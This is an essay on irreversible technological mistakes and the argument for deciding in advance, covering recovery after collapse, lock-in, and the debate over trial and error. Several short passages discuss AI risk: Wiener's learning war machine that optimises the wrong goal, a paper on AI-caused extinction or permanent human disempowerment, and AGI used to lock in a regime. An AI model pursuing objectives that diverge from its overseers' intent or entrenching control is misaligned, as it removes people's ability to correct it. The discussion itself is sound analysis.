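# Technological mistakes that cannot be undone, and the case for planning ahead

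## The argument for planning ahead and where it came from

A technological mistake is irreversible when later people cannot undo its main effects without intolerable sacrifice. Since the 1950s, some mathematicians, philosophers and physicists have worried that people cannot deal with such mistakes by trial and error, the method that made fire, cars and factories tolerably safe. In trial and error, people use a technology, something goes wrong, and engineers, courts and legislators change the design or the rules so that it goes wrong less often. This works only if people can still make those changes after the early failures. The argument for planning ahead is that when one failure could end civilisation or fix its course for good, people have to make some decisions before they have the evidence that would normally guide them.

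### The argument in five steps

Writers on the subject put the case in different ways, but most versions share the same skeleton:

1. Societies usually make technology safe by correcting failures after they happen.
2. Correction needs survivors, time and a way back.
3. Some technologies could produce failures that leave none of these.
4. As technology grows more powerful, such failures become more likely or more severe.
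5. So, for these technologies, people must make some choices in advance.

Premise 3 is stronger than the argument requires. If correction needs survivors, time and a means of restoring what was lost, then a failure that removes any one of them prevents it. A war that kills everyone leaves no survivors, and a process that finishes before anybody understands it leaves no time. An organism that spreads through the soil may leave plenty of people with plenty of time but no way to restore what was there before. These failures call for quite different preparations, so anyone who argues for planning ahead for a particular technology should say which of the three would be missing.

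The argument depends less on premise 4, by contrast, than it seems to. Even if the danger were constant, the first three premises would support the conclusion for whatever technologies premise 3 covers. Premise 4 adds urgency, because if it is true, a society that has got by without much planning can take little comfort from its record.

The argument also assumes, without stating it, that avoiding the failure is worth the drawbacks of choosing in advance, including any benefits people give up if the fear turns out to be groundless. It needs this premise because steps 1 to 4 describe how things are, while step 5 is about what people should do. Most readers will accept the premise for human extinction but may well not accept it for the loss of some wild plants. The conclusion also covers only some choices and leaves open whether to choose a ban, a delay, a sealed trial, or a release with remedies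 ready.

Such a case can be tested one premise at a time. The natural place to start is with premises 2 and 3, which depend on whether anyone could undo the mistake, because if someone could, ordinary correction would be enough. Premise 1 raises the question of how much people can learn beforehand from trials and forecasts, though giving up trials has its own dangers. Assessing premise 4 requires estimating the chance of something that has never happened, as well as what is at stake. Judging the stakes means comparing collapse and stagnation with a long, expanding future and asking how narrow the range of very good futures is. The conclusion then depends on whether to act now or wait, which rule to follow when nobody can agree on the probabilities, and what to prepare while the plan can still be corrected.

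### An example and some terms

Suppose a company has engineered a soil microbe that lives among the roots of crops and raises their yields. Farmers could grow more food on the same land, and in places with poor soil the microbe might prevent a year of hunger. But nobody could recall it after its release. It reproduces by itself, and wind, water, boots and machinery carry it from field to field. No one could find every cell, or kill them all without killing much else in the soil. A carmaker that finds a faulty brake can recall the cars and stop making more, but closing the microbe's factory would not stop the microbe from multiplying.

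In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) discussed tiny self-replicating machines that might escape and consume living matter, and listed several ways to prevent this. Engineers could build machines that do not replicate, make them depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, confine them to sealed environments, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. Similar measures might contain the company's microbe, but farmers would have to keep buying a microbe that cannot reproduce, or keep supplying the rare chemical to one that depends on it. The example microbe has none of these safeguards. Whether to include them is a choice in the sense of step 5, and the company can make it only before the release.

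If the microbe did serious harm, its release would be an *irreversible mistake*, meaning an error whose main effects later people could not undo with any amount of money and labour they could bear to spend. The definition includes this limit because, with unlimited money and labour, someone might conceivably sterilise and rebuild the soil of a continent. If the microbe did only good, its release could still be irreversible, but it would not be a mistake.

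The *margin of error* is how far a choice can miss its aim before people permanently lose most of what they hoped for. The margin is wide if the microbe can spread much further than its makers intended without displacing anything important, and narrow if a slight advantage over native microbes determines whether the soil stays fertile.

An *existential catastrophe* is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential, and *existential risk* is the risk of such an event. Many irreversible mistakes are far less severe. Permanently ruined soil across one region would be dreadful, but people elsewhere could carry on. For the microbe to cause an existential catastrophe, it would have to wreck farming nearly everywhere, and any survivors would have to fail to recover.

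Finally, *deep uncertainty* means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. They could easily disagree about all three in the case of the microbe. Ecologists may differ over how soil communities work, and so over how likely the microbe is to displace its neighbours. Farmers with failing crops may differ with conservationists over how bad that would be.

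### Where the idea came from

For about 150 years, industrial societies had room to expand, and expansion absorbed the tensions that new machines created. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) called this room a safety factor and thought it was running out. He argued that human habits and reaction times set the pace of most activities, so faster transport and communication mainly let people carry out larger activities in the same time rather than finish sooner. Each advance widened the area that a single operation could affect. That area could not grow beyond the earth, and von Neumann thought it was close to that limit. His most pressing example was nuclear weapons. He predicted that existing nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900.

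This argument supports premise 4 and includes a mechanism, but it supports premise 3 only in part. An effect that covers the whole earth leaves no untouched region to help the rest recover, but it need not be permanent. One of von Neumann's examples was the dust from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, which reflected sunlight away from the planet and stayed in the stratosphere for about three years.

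Von Neumann also rejected a ban on dangerous technologies. He argued that useful and harmful techniques are too closely linked to separate, and that whoever broke the ban would gain a military advantage. Enforcing it would require a worldwide authority so effective that its existence would mean the world had already solved its international problems. The forum post *Can We Survive Technology by John von Neumann* quotes his alternative, "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". At the end of the essay, reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he called it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe in advance and named only patience, flexibility and intelligence as the human qualities required.

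Von Neumann is therefore an imperfect precedent for step 5, though a better one than he first appears. The long sequence of small decisions he described would be ordinary trial and error, except that he said the decisions must be "correct". If one wrong decision could be final, getting each of them right takes some foresight. He denied that anybody could write the whole plan beforehand, but step 5 does not require a whole plan. His grounds for hope seem weaker, because although he observed that humanity had come through similar tests before, by his own account it had done so with a safety factor that was now disappearing.

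Five years later, Norbert Wiener (1960) wrote about the shortage of time in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in organisms and machines, was writing about machines that learn. He allowed that people may in principle come to understand anything a machine does, but they may not understand it until long after the machine has finished, when criticism is no longer of any use. An off switch does not solve this problem, because operators who are able to stop a machine may not know until too late that they should. Wiener compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he gets no signal of his body's position.

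His ordinary example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. Other factory owners can learn from his mistake. His extreme example was a machine that learns to direct a nuclear war. Its programmers could not train it on real wars, because enough of them to be instructive "would probably see humanity already wiped out". They would have to use war games instead, and if the rules for winning differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival. The same problem extends well beyond war machines, because people who use a model to avoid the danger of a real trial risk relying on a model that is wrong.

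Wiener concluded that when an action is too "fast and irrevocable" for anyone to interrupt, people should be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they give the machine is the one they really want. He expected trouble from a difference in time scales whichever side was faster. With the microbe, people would be the faster side, since farmers and ministries work to yearly budgets while damage to the soil might build up over decades.

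Neither man offered a rule for choosing in ignorance, but the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) began to work towards one in *Technology and Responsibility*. He asked why older moral codes had not needed such a rule. Their commands, such as loving one's neighbour, concerned people who shared the same place and time, and nobody blamed a well-meaning person for remote effects. The effects of modern technology are large, irreversible and cumulative, so each generation acts in circumstances its predecessors never met, "for which the lessons of experience are powerless". Jonas concluded that people now have a duty to know what their actions will do. But their ability to predict lags behind their ability to act, so they also have a duty to recognise their ignorance.

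The rule came from Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) quotes it as "to give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". Jonas defended the rule on the grounds that the stakes are large and the forecasts are poor. Both grounds rested on an axiom that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. This is a very strong form of the value premise that the five steps leave unstated, and Dinneen notes that Jonas at first asserted the obligation without proof. Jonas also recommended a "heuristics of fear", a deliberate effort to imagine what might be lost, because people recognise what they do not want sooner than what they do. He was less concerned about nuclear war, which people already fear, than about slow damage from growing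 production, consumption and population.

In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand Guillaume (2019) distinguishes Jonas's rule from the precautionary principle, which many readers trace to him. Under that principle, governments may act against a serious environmental danger before the science is settled, but their measures are provisional and they adjust them as knowledge improves. Jonas thought the uncertainty would never go away, and for him the mere possibility of the worst case was enough, whatever its probability. That makes his rule forceful but rather hard to use. Somebody can always describe a world in which the microbe ruins the soil everywhere, and somebody else can describe one in which, without the microbe, famine leads to wars that civilisation does not survive. If only possibility counts, both prophecies of doom have priority and the rule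 gives no answer, which is one reason to look at other decision rules.

The argument had nearly reached its present form by the time of Bostrom's paper. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He observed that car accidents, epidemics, earthquakes and world wars have happened many times, and that people learned to manage them by trial and error because humanity as a whole always survived. Existential risks allow no such trial and error. He called the reactive approach, in which people see what happens, limit the damage and learn from it, "unworkable", and argued for foresight and a willingness to bear the moral and economic burdens of prevention. He conceded in a footnote that people can sometimes learn about a full-sized disaster from milder versions, such as small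 meteor impacts.

Bostrom's first man-made example was the first test of an atomic bomb. Some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because people can act only on the best estimate they have. The case fits the five steps unusually well because the only possible trial was the explosion people feared, so the decision had to rest on calculation. It also counts against Jonas's rule, under which a groundless fear would have been enough to stop the test. Bostrom also pointed out that foresight may not prevent a danger, since people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union and it happened anyway.

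The best-known popular version is the physicist Max Tegmark's *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up* (2016). People invented fire before fire extinguishers and cars before seat belts, and gaining wisdom after the technology did little lasting harm. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future strong AI, he wrote, people need to get things right the first time, "because that might be the only time we'll have". Like von Neumann, he offered a mechanism for premise 4: each breakthrough helps people make the next one, so technological power compounds. He attributed much of the lag in wisdom to incentives, since people who each follow their own incentives can end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

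The comparison confuses a technology with particular failures of that technology. By Tegmark's own count, the world has come close to accidental nuclear war more than a dozen times. People have therefore survived many mistakes with nuclear weapons, and only certain mistakes with them would be impossible to correct. The same will be true of most technologies, including the microbe, so premise 3 is a claim about particular failures rather than whole technologies.

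Tegmark returned to the theme in 2017, in New Hampshire Public Radio's *How To Make AI The Best Thing To Happen To Us*, where he called even a single mistake with such technologies unacceptable. His model was the Apollo programme, whose leaders thought through everything that could go wrong before they sent astronauts to the moon. But they also flew rockets without crews first, and they learned from a 1967 launch-pad test in which a fire killed three astronauts. NASA redesigned the capsule before sending a crew up in it.

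## Deciding whether a mistake could be undone

After the launch-pad fire, NASA could not bring the three astronauts back, but it could correct the capsule. The agency's engineers were alive, they saw the failure at once, they could design something safer, their managers could keep crews off the rocket until it was ready, and the country could afford to wait. Without any one of these, the fault would have stayed. So anyone who wants to know whether people could undo a particular mistake can ask five questions in order:

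1. Does anyone survive who could make the repair?
2. Would they notice the harm while a repair would still work?
3. Does a means of repair exist, or could they develop one in time?
4. Could they get the people with power to use it?
5. What would the repair cost, and could they bear it?

If the answer to any question is a firm "no", the mistake is irreversible and the remaining questions are unnecessary. A "yes" is less conclusive because it may not stay true. A company could probably sterilise the soil of one trial field a week after planting the example microbe there, but it certainly could not sterilise a continent's soil ten years later. Someone also has to say beforehand which effects matter, because the answer can differ between them, as when NASA could undo the bad design but not the deaths.

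Somebody would almost certainly survive the microbe. Noticing the harm would be harder, because yields would rise at first, and if the soil then declined over decades, farmers might blame the weather unless somebody had kept untreated fields for comparison. To repair the damage, researchers might breed a virus that kills the microbe, but a virus that spreads through soil by itself would be another release that nobody could recall, so the same five questions would apply to it. Even if the virus worked, governments would have to order its use, and one whose voters had got used to cheap bread could refuse and let the microbe spread back across the border. The cost depends on how far the damage has gone. A province that loses three harvests can buy food from elsewhere, but if every province loses them at once, there is nowhere to buy it.

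### Extinction, collapse and lock-in

A mistake can be permanent in three ways, and a different obstacle prevents repair in each. After extinction, nobody is left to make the repair. In a collapse without recovery, people survive but never regain the means to make it, or can never spare the labour. In a lock-in, people may have the means and the labour, but those in power do not want the repair and nobody can force them to allow it.

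*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar division for artificial intelligence, into extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term future, perhaps while living in comfort. The paper treats the failure to recover as something that needs its own evidence. Showing that a technology could wreck the world's power grids does not show that people could never rebuild them. The paper also points out that a recovered civilisation need not have today's institutions or technologies, only enough capacity for a viable future. Most of the estimates below concern a return to industrial technology, which may be more than recovery requires.

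People could not undo human extinction, because none would be left. How much value it would destroy depends partly on whether another civilisation would take humanity's place. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures*, it is more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. Together, these estimates imply about a one-in-four chance that the region would stay empty. MacAskill adds that the most likely causes of human extinction would also threaten the Earth's habitability for other life.

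### Whether survivors of a collapse would recover

A collapse becomes permanent if the survivors die out or never rebuild. Luisa Rodriguez produced the most detailed estimates of the risk that they die out, in a 2020 study with funding from the Forethought Foundation. She defined a collapse as the simultaneous failure of nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and effective government for more than six months. She then judged how likely various collapses were to cause extinction within about a generation.

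| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and a nuclear winter or similar | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% to 99.9999% | 80,000 to 8,000 | None assumed | Passes 50% somewhere in this range |

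She argues that stored food and other goods left by the dead would keep some of the survivors alive for a year or more, long enough that they could learn to farm, fish and hunt. Repopulating the Earth would take only 100 to 1,000 people with a reasonable balance of the sexes. Survivors would live in many scattered groups, so a drought or an epidemic that killed one group would usually miss the rest.

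The last point rests on simple arithmetic. If N groups each have the same independent chance p of dying out, the chance that they all die out is p to the power N. With 800,000 survivors in 80 groups of 10,000, and a 90% chance that any given group dies out, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 5,000. At 99% per group, it rises to 45%. Rodriguez thought 90% was the highest plausible figure for groups of that size. If the survivors lived in only eight groups of 100,000, she would have put the risk to each at no more than 80%, which makes the chance of extinction at most just under 17%.

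Rodriguez's calculation depends on the groups' fates being independent. If there is a 10% chance of something that kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 10%, however many groups there are. She acknowledged that a nuclear winter would affect all the survivors to some degree, and that her calculation understates the danger to the extent that their fates are linked. Her method fits the microbe particularly badly, because her survivors feed themselves mainly by farming once the stores run out, and a microbe that had ruined soils nearly everywhere would threaten all of them. Her estimate of "fairly unlikely" therefore can't simply be applied to the microbe.

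The estimates are uncertain for other reasons too. Rodriguez reported spending five to ten hours on how people would live without modern food, water and power, and about an hour on whether the scattered survivors of her worst case would withstand natural disasters. She also described fit, well-supplied European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well, including the Franklin expedition in the Arctic and the Burke and Wills expedition in Australia. But she argued that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, and that even if only a tenth could carry on, more than 50 million people would very likely still know how to feed themselves. Readers disagreed about the mildest case. One argued that half the people could run the best half of the farms and power stations, so industry would not collapse. Another replied that workers might not turn up in a pandemic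 that deadly.

The survivors might also live on for thousands of years without rebuilding. Rodriguez considered this possibility in a companion draft on technological stagnation. She wrote it in 2019 and 2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. She supposed that people had gone back to hunting and gathering. Humans took roughly 250,000 years to get from the first *Homo sapiens* to technological society, and she judged that leftover books, machines and skills would make the second attempt between 3 and 90 times as fast. This gave her a best guess of 100 to 3,700 years for rebuilding and a pessimistic estimate of 1,000 to 33,000.

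In *How long until recovery after collapse?*, Florian Jehn (2024) instead based his estimate on the pace of past societies and made no numerical allowance for anything left over from before the collapse. He allowed about 2,000 years to get from hunting and gathering to settled farming, 2,500 more to reach a complex pre-industrial state (from a study that fitted a growth curve to the histories of 23 regions), and 500 to industrialise. The total is about 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. China cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it used techniques from countries that had already industrialised, and no such countries would exist after a worldwide collapse.

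These figures are estimates of how long recovery would take if it happened, not how likely it is. Rodriguez put the chance that humanity would get back to technological civilisation at 97% to 99.99%. She took the natural risk of extinction as 1 in 870,000 a year, an estimate based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived natural threats, and added it up over the time recovery would need. The total is about 0.01% over 100 years and a little under 4% over 33,000 years. Her range is therefore the chance that natural threats do not wipe out humanity while it is rebuilding, assuming that it will rebuild if it has enough time. She has since come to think that stagnation is more likely than she previously thought, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not come back down for hundreds of thousands of years.

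The assumption is fairly safe for farming, which began independently in several parts of the world after the last glacial period. It is much less safe for industry, which has arisen independently only once, in Britain, and historians disagree about why. Some think the Roman Empire and Song China came close to industrialising, in which case industry should return fairly readily. Others think it took a rare combination of coal, high wages, institutions and scientific culture. Rodriguez tried to estimate the wait by assuming that industrialisation has a constant chance of happening each year. If it had a 50% chance of happening as early as it did, then in 90% of reruns of history it would arrive between 500 and 30,000 years after farming. If that chance was only 10%, the average wait would be about 90,000 years. We cannot tell from one event which of these is nearer the truth.

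The survivors would also have less fuel to burn. A Happier World's video script summarising a chapter of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* considers a catastrophe that kills 99% of people and leaves 80 million. It concludes that they would probably re-industrialise, perhaps over centuries, but would find it extremely hard if the easily reached coal had gone. One of Jehn's readers went further and argued that only cheap fossil energy made industry possible, so a society without it would probably never re-industrialise. Others think some accessible deposits remain. Survivors could also melt down metals that had already been refined. Rodriguez similarly concluded that scarcer natural resources would slow recovery, while leftover machines and materials would speed it up.

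Fuel seems the most worrying of these stocks, because nobody can reuse coal after burning it. If the remaining seams are too deep to work without powered pumps, it would not help much that fewer survivors would have more coal each.

Knowledge has a different weakness, because it is useful only while there are people who can apply it. Prisoners of war in the Second World War could make radio receivers with rusty razor blades and pencil graphite because some of them knew how a radio worked. Rodriguez expected recovery to become much harder once everyone who had run the old systems was dead. Books and seed vaults would help if people could still read the books and find the vaults.

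Past recoveries are some encouragement, though less than people sometimes think. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, and the population recovered in about two centuries. The city of Rome took about 1,400 years to pass its ancient peak population. But in both cases there were functioning societies elsewhere, and no known collapse has killed more than 20% of the world's people. A worldwide collapse would leave no outside region to help, so von Neumann's worry about effects as large as the Earth applies here.

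Haydn Belfield reviewed these questions in "Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk", a chapter of *How Worlds Collapse*. Summarizing it in a comment on A Happier World's script, he called both extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse unlikely but impossible to rule out. That seems about right on this evidence, though the recovery of industry is probably more doubtful than human survival. A society could also rebuild its industry and still be unable to correct its mistakes. Belfield thought it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world, because they might be much worse for future progress than today's.

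### How a society could become impossible to change

Many people who think about the very long run doubt that anything short of extinction could have permanent effects. They reason that societies have always changed, so the effects of any choice should "wash out" until they make no predictable difference. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues against this view. It looks for effects that could easily have gone the other way, that would last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that would predictably change how good the future is. Lock-in is an extreme case. It can happen even when change is possible, if rulers who could change their society never choose to.

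MacAskill thinks societies have changed so much because people who wanted to control the future lacked the tools, and because something always upset their plans. He thinks technology could change both. His argument assumes a reasonable chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can, will arrive within our lifetimes and set off explosive technological progress.

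Four of his mechanisms would give people greater control over the future:

- **AGI-based institutions.** A dominant government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of the police and military machines, and store copies of it in many places. Whenever its successors had learned and changed, officials could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of the American founders to interpret their own text. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way.
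- **Immortality.** Death removes every ruler sooner or later. Digital minds need not age, and medicine might stop people ageing. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who could upload his mind and staff the government, police and army with copies of himself.
- **Designing beings.** Children do not fully share their parents' values, and that has been a source of change. People who can choose the preferences of the next generation, whether artificial or biological, could put an end to it. No dictator is necessary. A well-meaning majority might simply make sure that its successors agree with it.
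- **Self-modification.** People might fix their own beliefs so that no evidence could shift them, as a zealot might do out of devotion or others under social pressure. This matters in the long run mainly if those people also keep power.

The rest would reduce disruption. Once people had invented nearly everything possible, no new technology would upset the established order, and better forecasting would protect rulers from floods, epidemics and their own mistakes. If one group held most of the world's power, it would face little outside competition. Even if no group did, territory might become much easier to defend than to conquer, so whoever held it first could keep it. MacAskill thinks this is more likely than not for star systems, because an attacker would have to cross light-years in full view. He does not count it as lock-in by itself, since ideas could still spread between the defenders.

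A regime might not need all of this at the start. In what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, leaders who are secure for 10 years use the time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. Whether that leads to permanence depends on the hazard rate, h(t), which is the chance per year that the regime ends, given that it has lasted until then. The chance that it is still in place at time t is

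S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

and it can last for ever only if the hazard, added up over all future time, comes to a finite total. Roughly, h(t) has to fall faster than 1/t.

Doubling the length of each term is not enough to make a regime permanent. Suppose the leaders run a 10% risk of losing power in every term. They then have about a 35% chance of getting through ten terms, or 10,230 years, and that chance keeps shrinking towards zero as the terms go on. If they also halve the risk each term, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about an 81% chance of lasting for ever. But if there is also a small risk that they can never reduce, the regime will eventually fall. At one in a million a year, it has an even chance of falling within about 690,000 years. Strict permanence is therefore very hard to achieve, but for the people living under a bad regime, 10,000 years of it would be little better.

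The historical evidence for lock-in is mixed. MacAskill lists attempts by rulers to make their values permanent, from the crusade that helped to wipe out Catharism in medieval Europe to the purges of Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot. These examples persuasively show that powerful people will attempt lock-in when they get the chance. But Hitler's regime lasted twelve years and Pol Pot's about four, and MacAskill himself notes that castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage. He replies that past flux need not continue, just as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably before settling in one slot. This shows that flux can end, but to believe that it will, one has to accept that the new tools would work nearly perfectly for a very long time. An AGI that enforces a constitution would have to apply it to situations its drafters never imagined, and even faithful copies of the original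 AGI might not handle those situations correctly.

MacAskill says he is not confident that these developments will occur. He expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes differ) to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Most of the variance would therefore remain in 2100. His case is a good reason not to assume that every bad regime will eventually fall, but it doesn't justify calling a particular law or treaty permanent without saying which mechanism would keep it in place.

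### Putting a number on partial irreversibility

Most of these answers are probabilities, so a mistake can be irreversible to a degree. The chance of a permanent loss through collapse is

P(permanent loss) = P(collapse) × P(no recovery, given collapse)

and the last term has two parts, because survivors may die out or may live on without rebuilding. If e is the chance that they die out, and s is the chance that they never rebuild if they do not die out, then

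P(no recovery, given collapse) = e + (1 − e) × s

Suppose, for illustration, that the microbe has a 2% chance of causing a worldwide collapse, that e is 5% and that s is 15%. The chance of no recovery after a collapse is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15, or about 19%. Multiplying this by 2% gives a chance of permanent loss of about 0.39%, or 1 in 260.

People often mistakenly call a serious harm permanent, which amounts to setting the chance of no recovery at 100%. In the example, they would report 2%, about five times too much. This mistake is easy to make when the damage is terrible. The atomic bomb killed around 140,000 people in Hiroshima and destroyed or damaged about 90% of its buildings, yet the city's population returned to its earlier level within a decade. The mistake can also do harm. A regulator who treats every serious harm as permanent will forbid things whose damage people could have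 repaired, and farmers in places with poor soil may go hungry as a result.

The opposite error is to assume that survival means recovery. This sets s at zero and lowers the answer to 0.1%, which is nearly four times too low. Anyone who quotes Rodriguez's first study as evidence that civilisation would recover is making this mistake, because she excluded both a second catastrophe and centuries of stagnation that end in extinction. In the example, s also affects the answer more than e does. Doubling e raises the final figure from 0.39% to 0.47%, while doubling s raises it to 0.67%. There is also less evidence about s than about any of the other numbers.

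Belfield's question adds another possible outcome, in which a society rebuilds but becomes locked into conditions much worse than today's. If that happened to a tenth of the societies that rebuilt, the chance of no real recovery would rise from 19% to 27%, and the chance of a permanent loss would rise to about 0.55%. The chance of a permanent lock-in without a collapse has to be calculated separately, by multiplying the chance that the regime forms by the chance that it never ends.

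Even if people would probably recover from any one collapse, the risk of never recovering adds up over several. If each collapse carried the same 19% chance of no recovery, the chance of recovering from three would be only about 53%. The real figure could well be lower, because each attempt to rebuild would leave less coal for the next.

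## Finding out what trials and forecasts can teach beforehand

When a mistake cannot be undone, people have to learn how to avoid it beforehand, from smaller trials, forecasts, or both. The company with the soil microbe could test it in pots and in a sealed greenhouse, and ask ecologists what it would do in the wild. How much the company would learn depends partly on the microbe, but people also disagree about how far to trust trials and forecasts in general.

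### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that demanding proof of safety in advance makes people less safe. He had already published this view when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas in March 1979. Within days he defended it in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist*. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, he argued, and engineers make later ones safer by finding out what went wrong. Requiring a guarantee that a new technology will do no harm would have ruled out the steam engine. It would stop people from trying anything new, and the old dangers would remain.

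Aaron Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) develops a general theory of two strategies for dealing with danger. Under anticipation, a central authority predicts dangers and prevents them, as when a law keeps a drug off the market until its maker proves it safe. Under resilience, people deal with dangers after they appear and learn to recover. An industry that can quickly develop drugs for an unexpected disease is one source of resilience. Wildavsky wanted a balance between the two strategies, but he thought modern governments relied far too much on anticipation.

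One of his reasons was that benefits and harms usually come from the same thing, so nobody can ban the harms alone. In Michael Phillips's interview *Aaron Wildavsky*, he pointed out that chlorine in drinking water forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen, and that people accept it because untreated water would make them ill in other ways. A ban can also push people towards something worse. In *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a favourable review of the book in Reason, Walter Olson wrote that if needless precautions raise air fares, more people drive between cities instead.

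Wildavsky also thought that forecasters were bad at predicting which dangers would prove real. He told Phillips that he had asked many people and searched the literature for any important development in his lifetime that somebody had predicted, and had found none. If he was right, people who guard against every predicted danger will spend much of their money on dangers that never arrive. Officials make this worse when they add a safety margin at every stage of an assessment. If they double the estimated danger at each of ten stages, the final figure is about 1,000 times their best estimate, and nobody can judge the real danger from it.

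Wildavsky's most ambitious claim was what he called the rule of sacrifice. Short (1990) quotes it in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* as the principle that the stability of the whole depends on "the risk taking or instability of the parts". For instance, a market economy adapts because some firms fail. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, describes how he supported the rule with work by the ecologist C. S. Holling, who found that populations in harsh, variable climates withstood extremes better than populations in mild, steady ones.

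Wildavsky's main evidence was that rich societies are safer than poor ones. In *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1980) observed that as industry and wealth grew between 1870 and 1970, people became safer from accidents and disease, except perhaps at the highest levels of wealth. In the book he compared the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year, which killed thousands. Money pays for sound buildings, hospitals and spare food, which help in emergencies that nobody foresaw. He also reasoned that if new technology did more harm than good, people would be getting sicker, but they were plainly getting healthier.

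This is good evidence that a long run of risk-taking has paid off on average, but it does not show that every further risk will. Martin Katzman (1988), reviewing *Searching for Safety*, accepted that the average effect was good but doubted that the same held for each further step, noting that people in Utah lived much longer than people in richer Nevada. Short added that governments deserve some of the credit for better health, because they monitored diseases and hazards more actively than Wildavsky would have liked. He also doubted that companies' short-term interests favour the kind of trial and error that makes people safer. A company that finds its microbe has damaged a test field has good reason to keep quiet, and if it does, nobody else learns from the error.

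### When a failure would leave nobody to learn

Wildavsky's evidence comes from errors that society as a whole survived, and as Bostrom noted, an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to learn from it. Short similarly warned that damage to the biosphere might be approaching a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. He called the assumptions behind Wildavsky's strong preference for resilience questionable at best and dangerous at worst.

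Wildavsky's own principles allow for the objection. The rule of sacrifice works only if a part can fail without bringing down the whole. He also wrote that backups make a system safer only if they fail independently, the same condition Rodriguez needed for her scattered groups of survivors. In his 1979 letter, he recommended a variety of energy sources so that people would have others if one failed, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were likely to dominate the industry. A microbe that spreads to every field would dominate farming whether or not anyone had planned it, so by this standard Wildavsky should have wanted to limit it too.

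Wildavsky had conceded the point earlier. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe, people would have to "anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". Yet Wildavsky told Phillips that prevention makes sense when people know what will happen, how and when it will happen, and what to do about it without making things worse, which is a much narrower exception. A new technology that might do permanent damage would meet the 1978 condition, but hardly anyone would understand it well enough to meet the other. Wildavsky never seems to have settled which condition should take priority.

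Wildavsky, for example, favoured releasing engineered organisms. He argued that even their critics thought harm unlikely, that nobody had yet "even got a cold" from the work, and that benefits such as frost-resistant crops were large and close at hand. He would probably have released the example microbe. That could be the right decision, but we cannot infer from a small chance of harm and a clean record so far how bad the harm would be or whether anyone could repair it.

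People can sometimes anticipate a danger without understanding it nearly as well as Wildavsky required. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Risk and Resilience For Unknown, Unquantifiable, Systemic, and Unlikely/Catastrophic Threats*, Seth Baum gives the example of Venice during the Black Death. The Venetians knew nothing about bacteria, but they knew something was spreading the disease, so they quarantined incoming ships. Baum thinks resilience would help much less against a superintelligent AI or extraterrestrials vastly more powerful than humanity, because people could do little to prepare to recover from an attack by either.

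### Whether people can prepare without predicting

Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who wrote about the social effects of nanotechnology, went further than Wildavsky and called predictability "irrelevant" to preparing for the future. They argued that people need a foundation of knowledge, the ability to learn from experience, close attention to the present, and healthy institutions that can adapt in time, none of which requires accurate prediction.

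Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, replied that all of these approaches depend on prediction. Relying on experience means predicting that its lessons will still apply. Close attention to the present helps only if present trends reveal something about what comes next. Even building a resilient institution requires predicting which kinds of institution will cope. He accepted that flexible plans and quick reactions are often sensible, but added that there may be traps people can avoid only if they foresee them.

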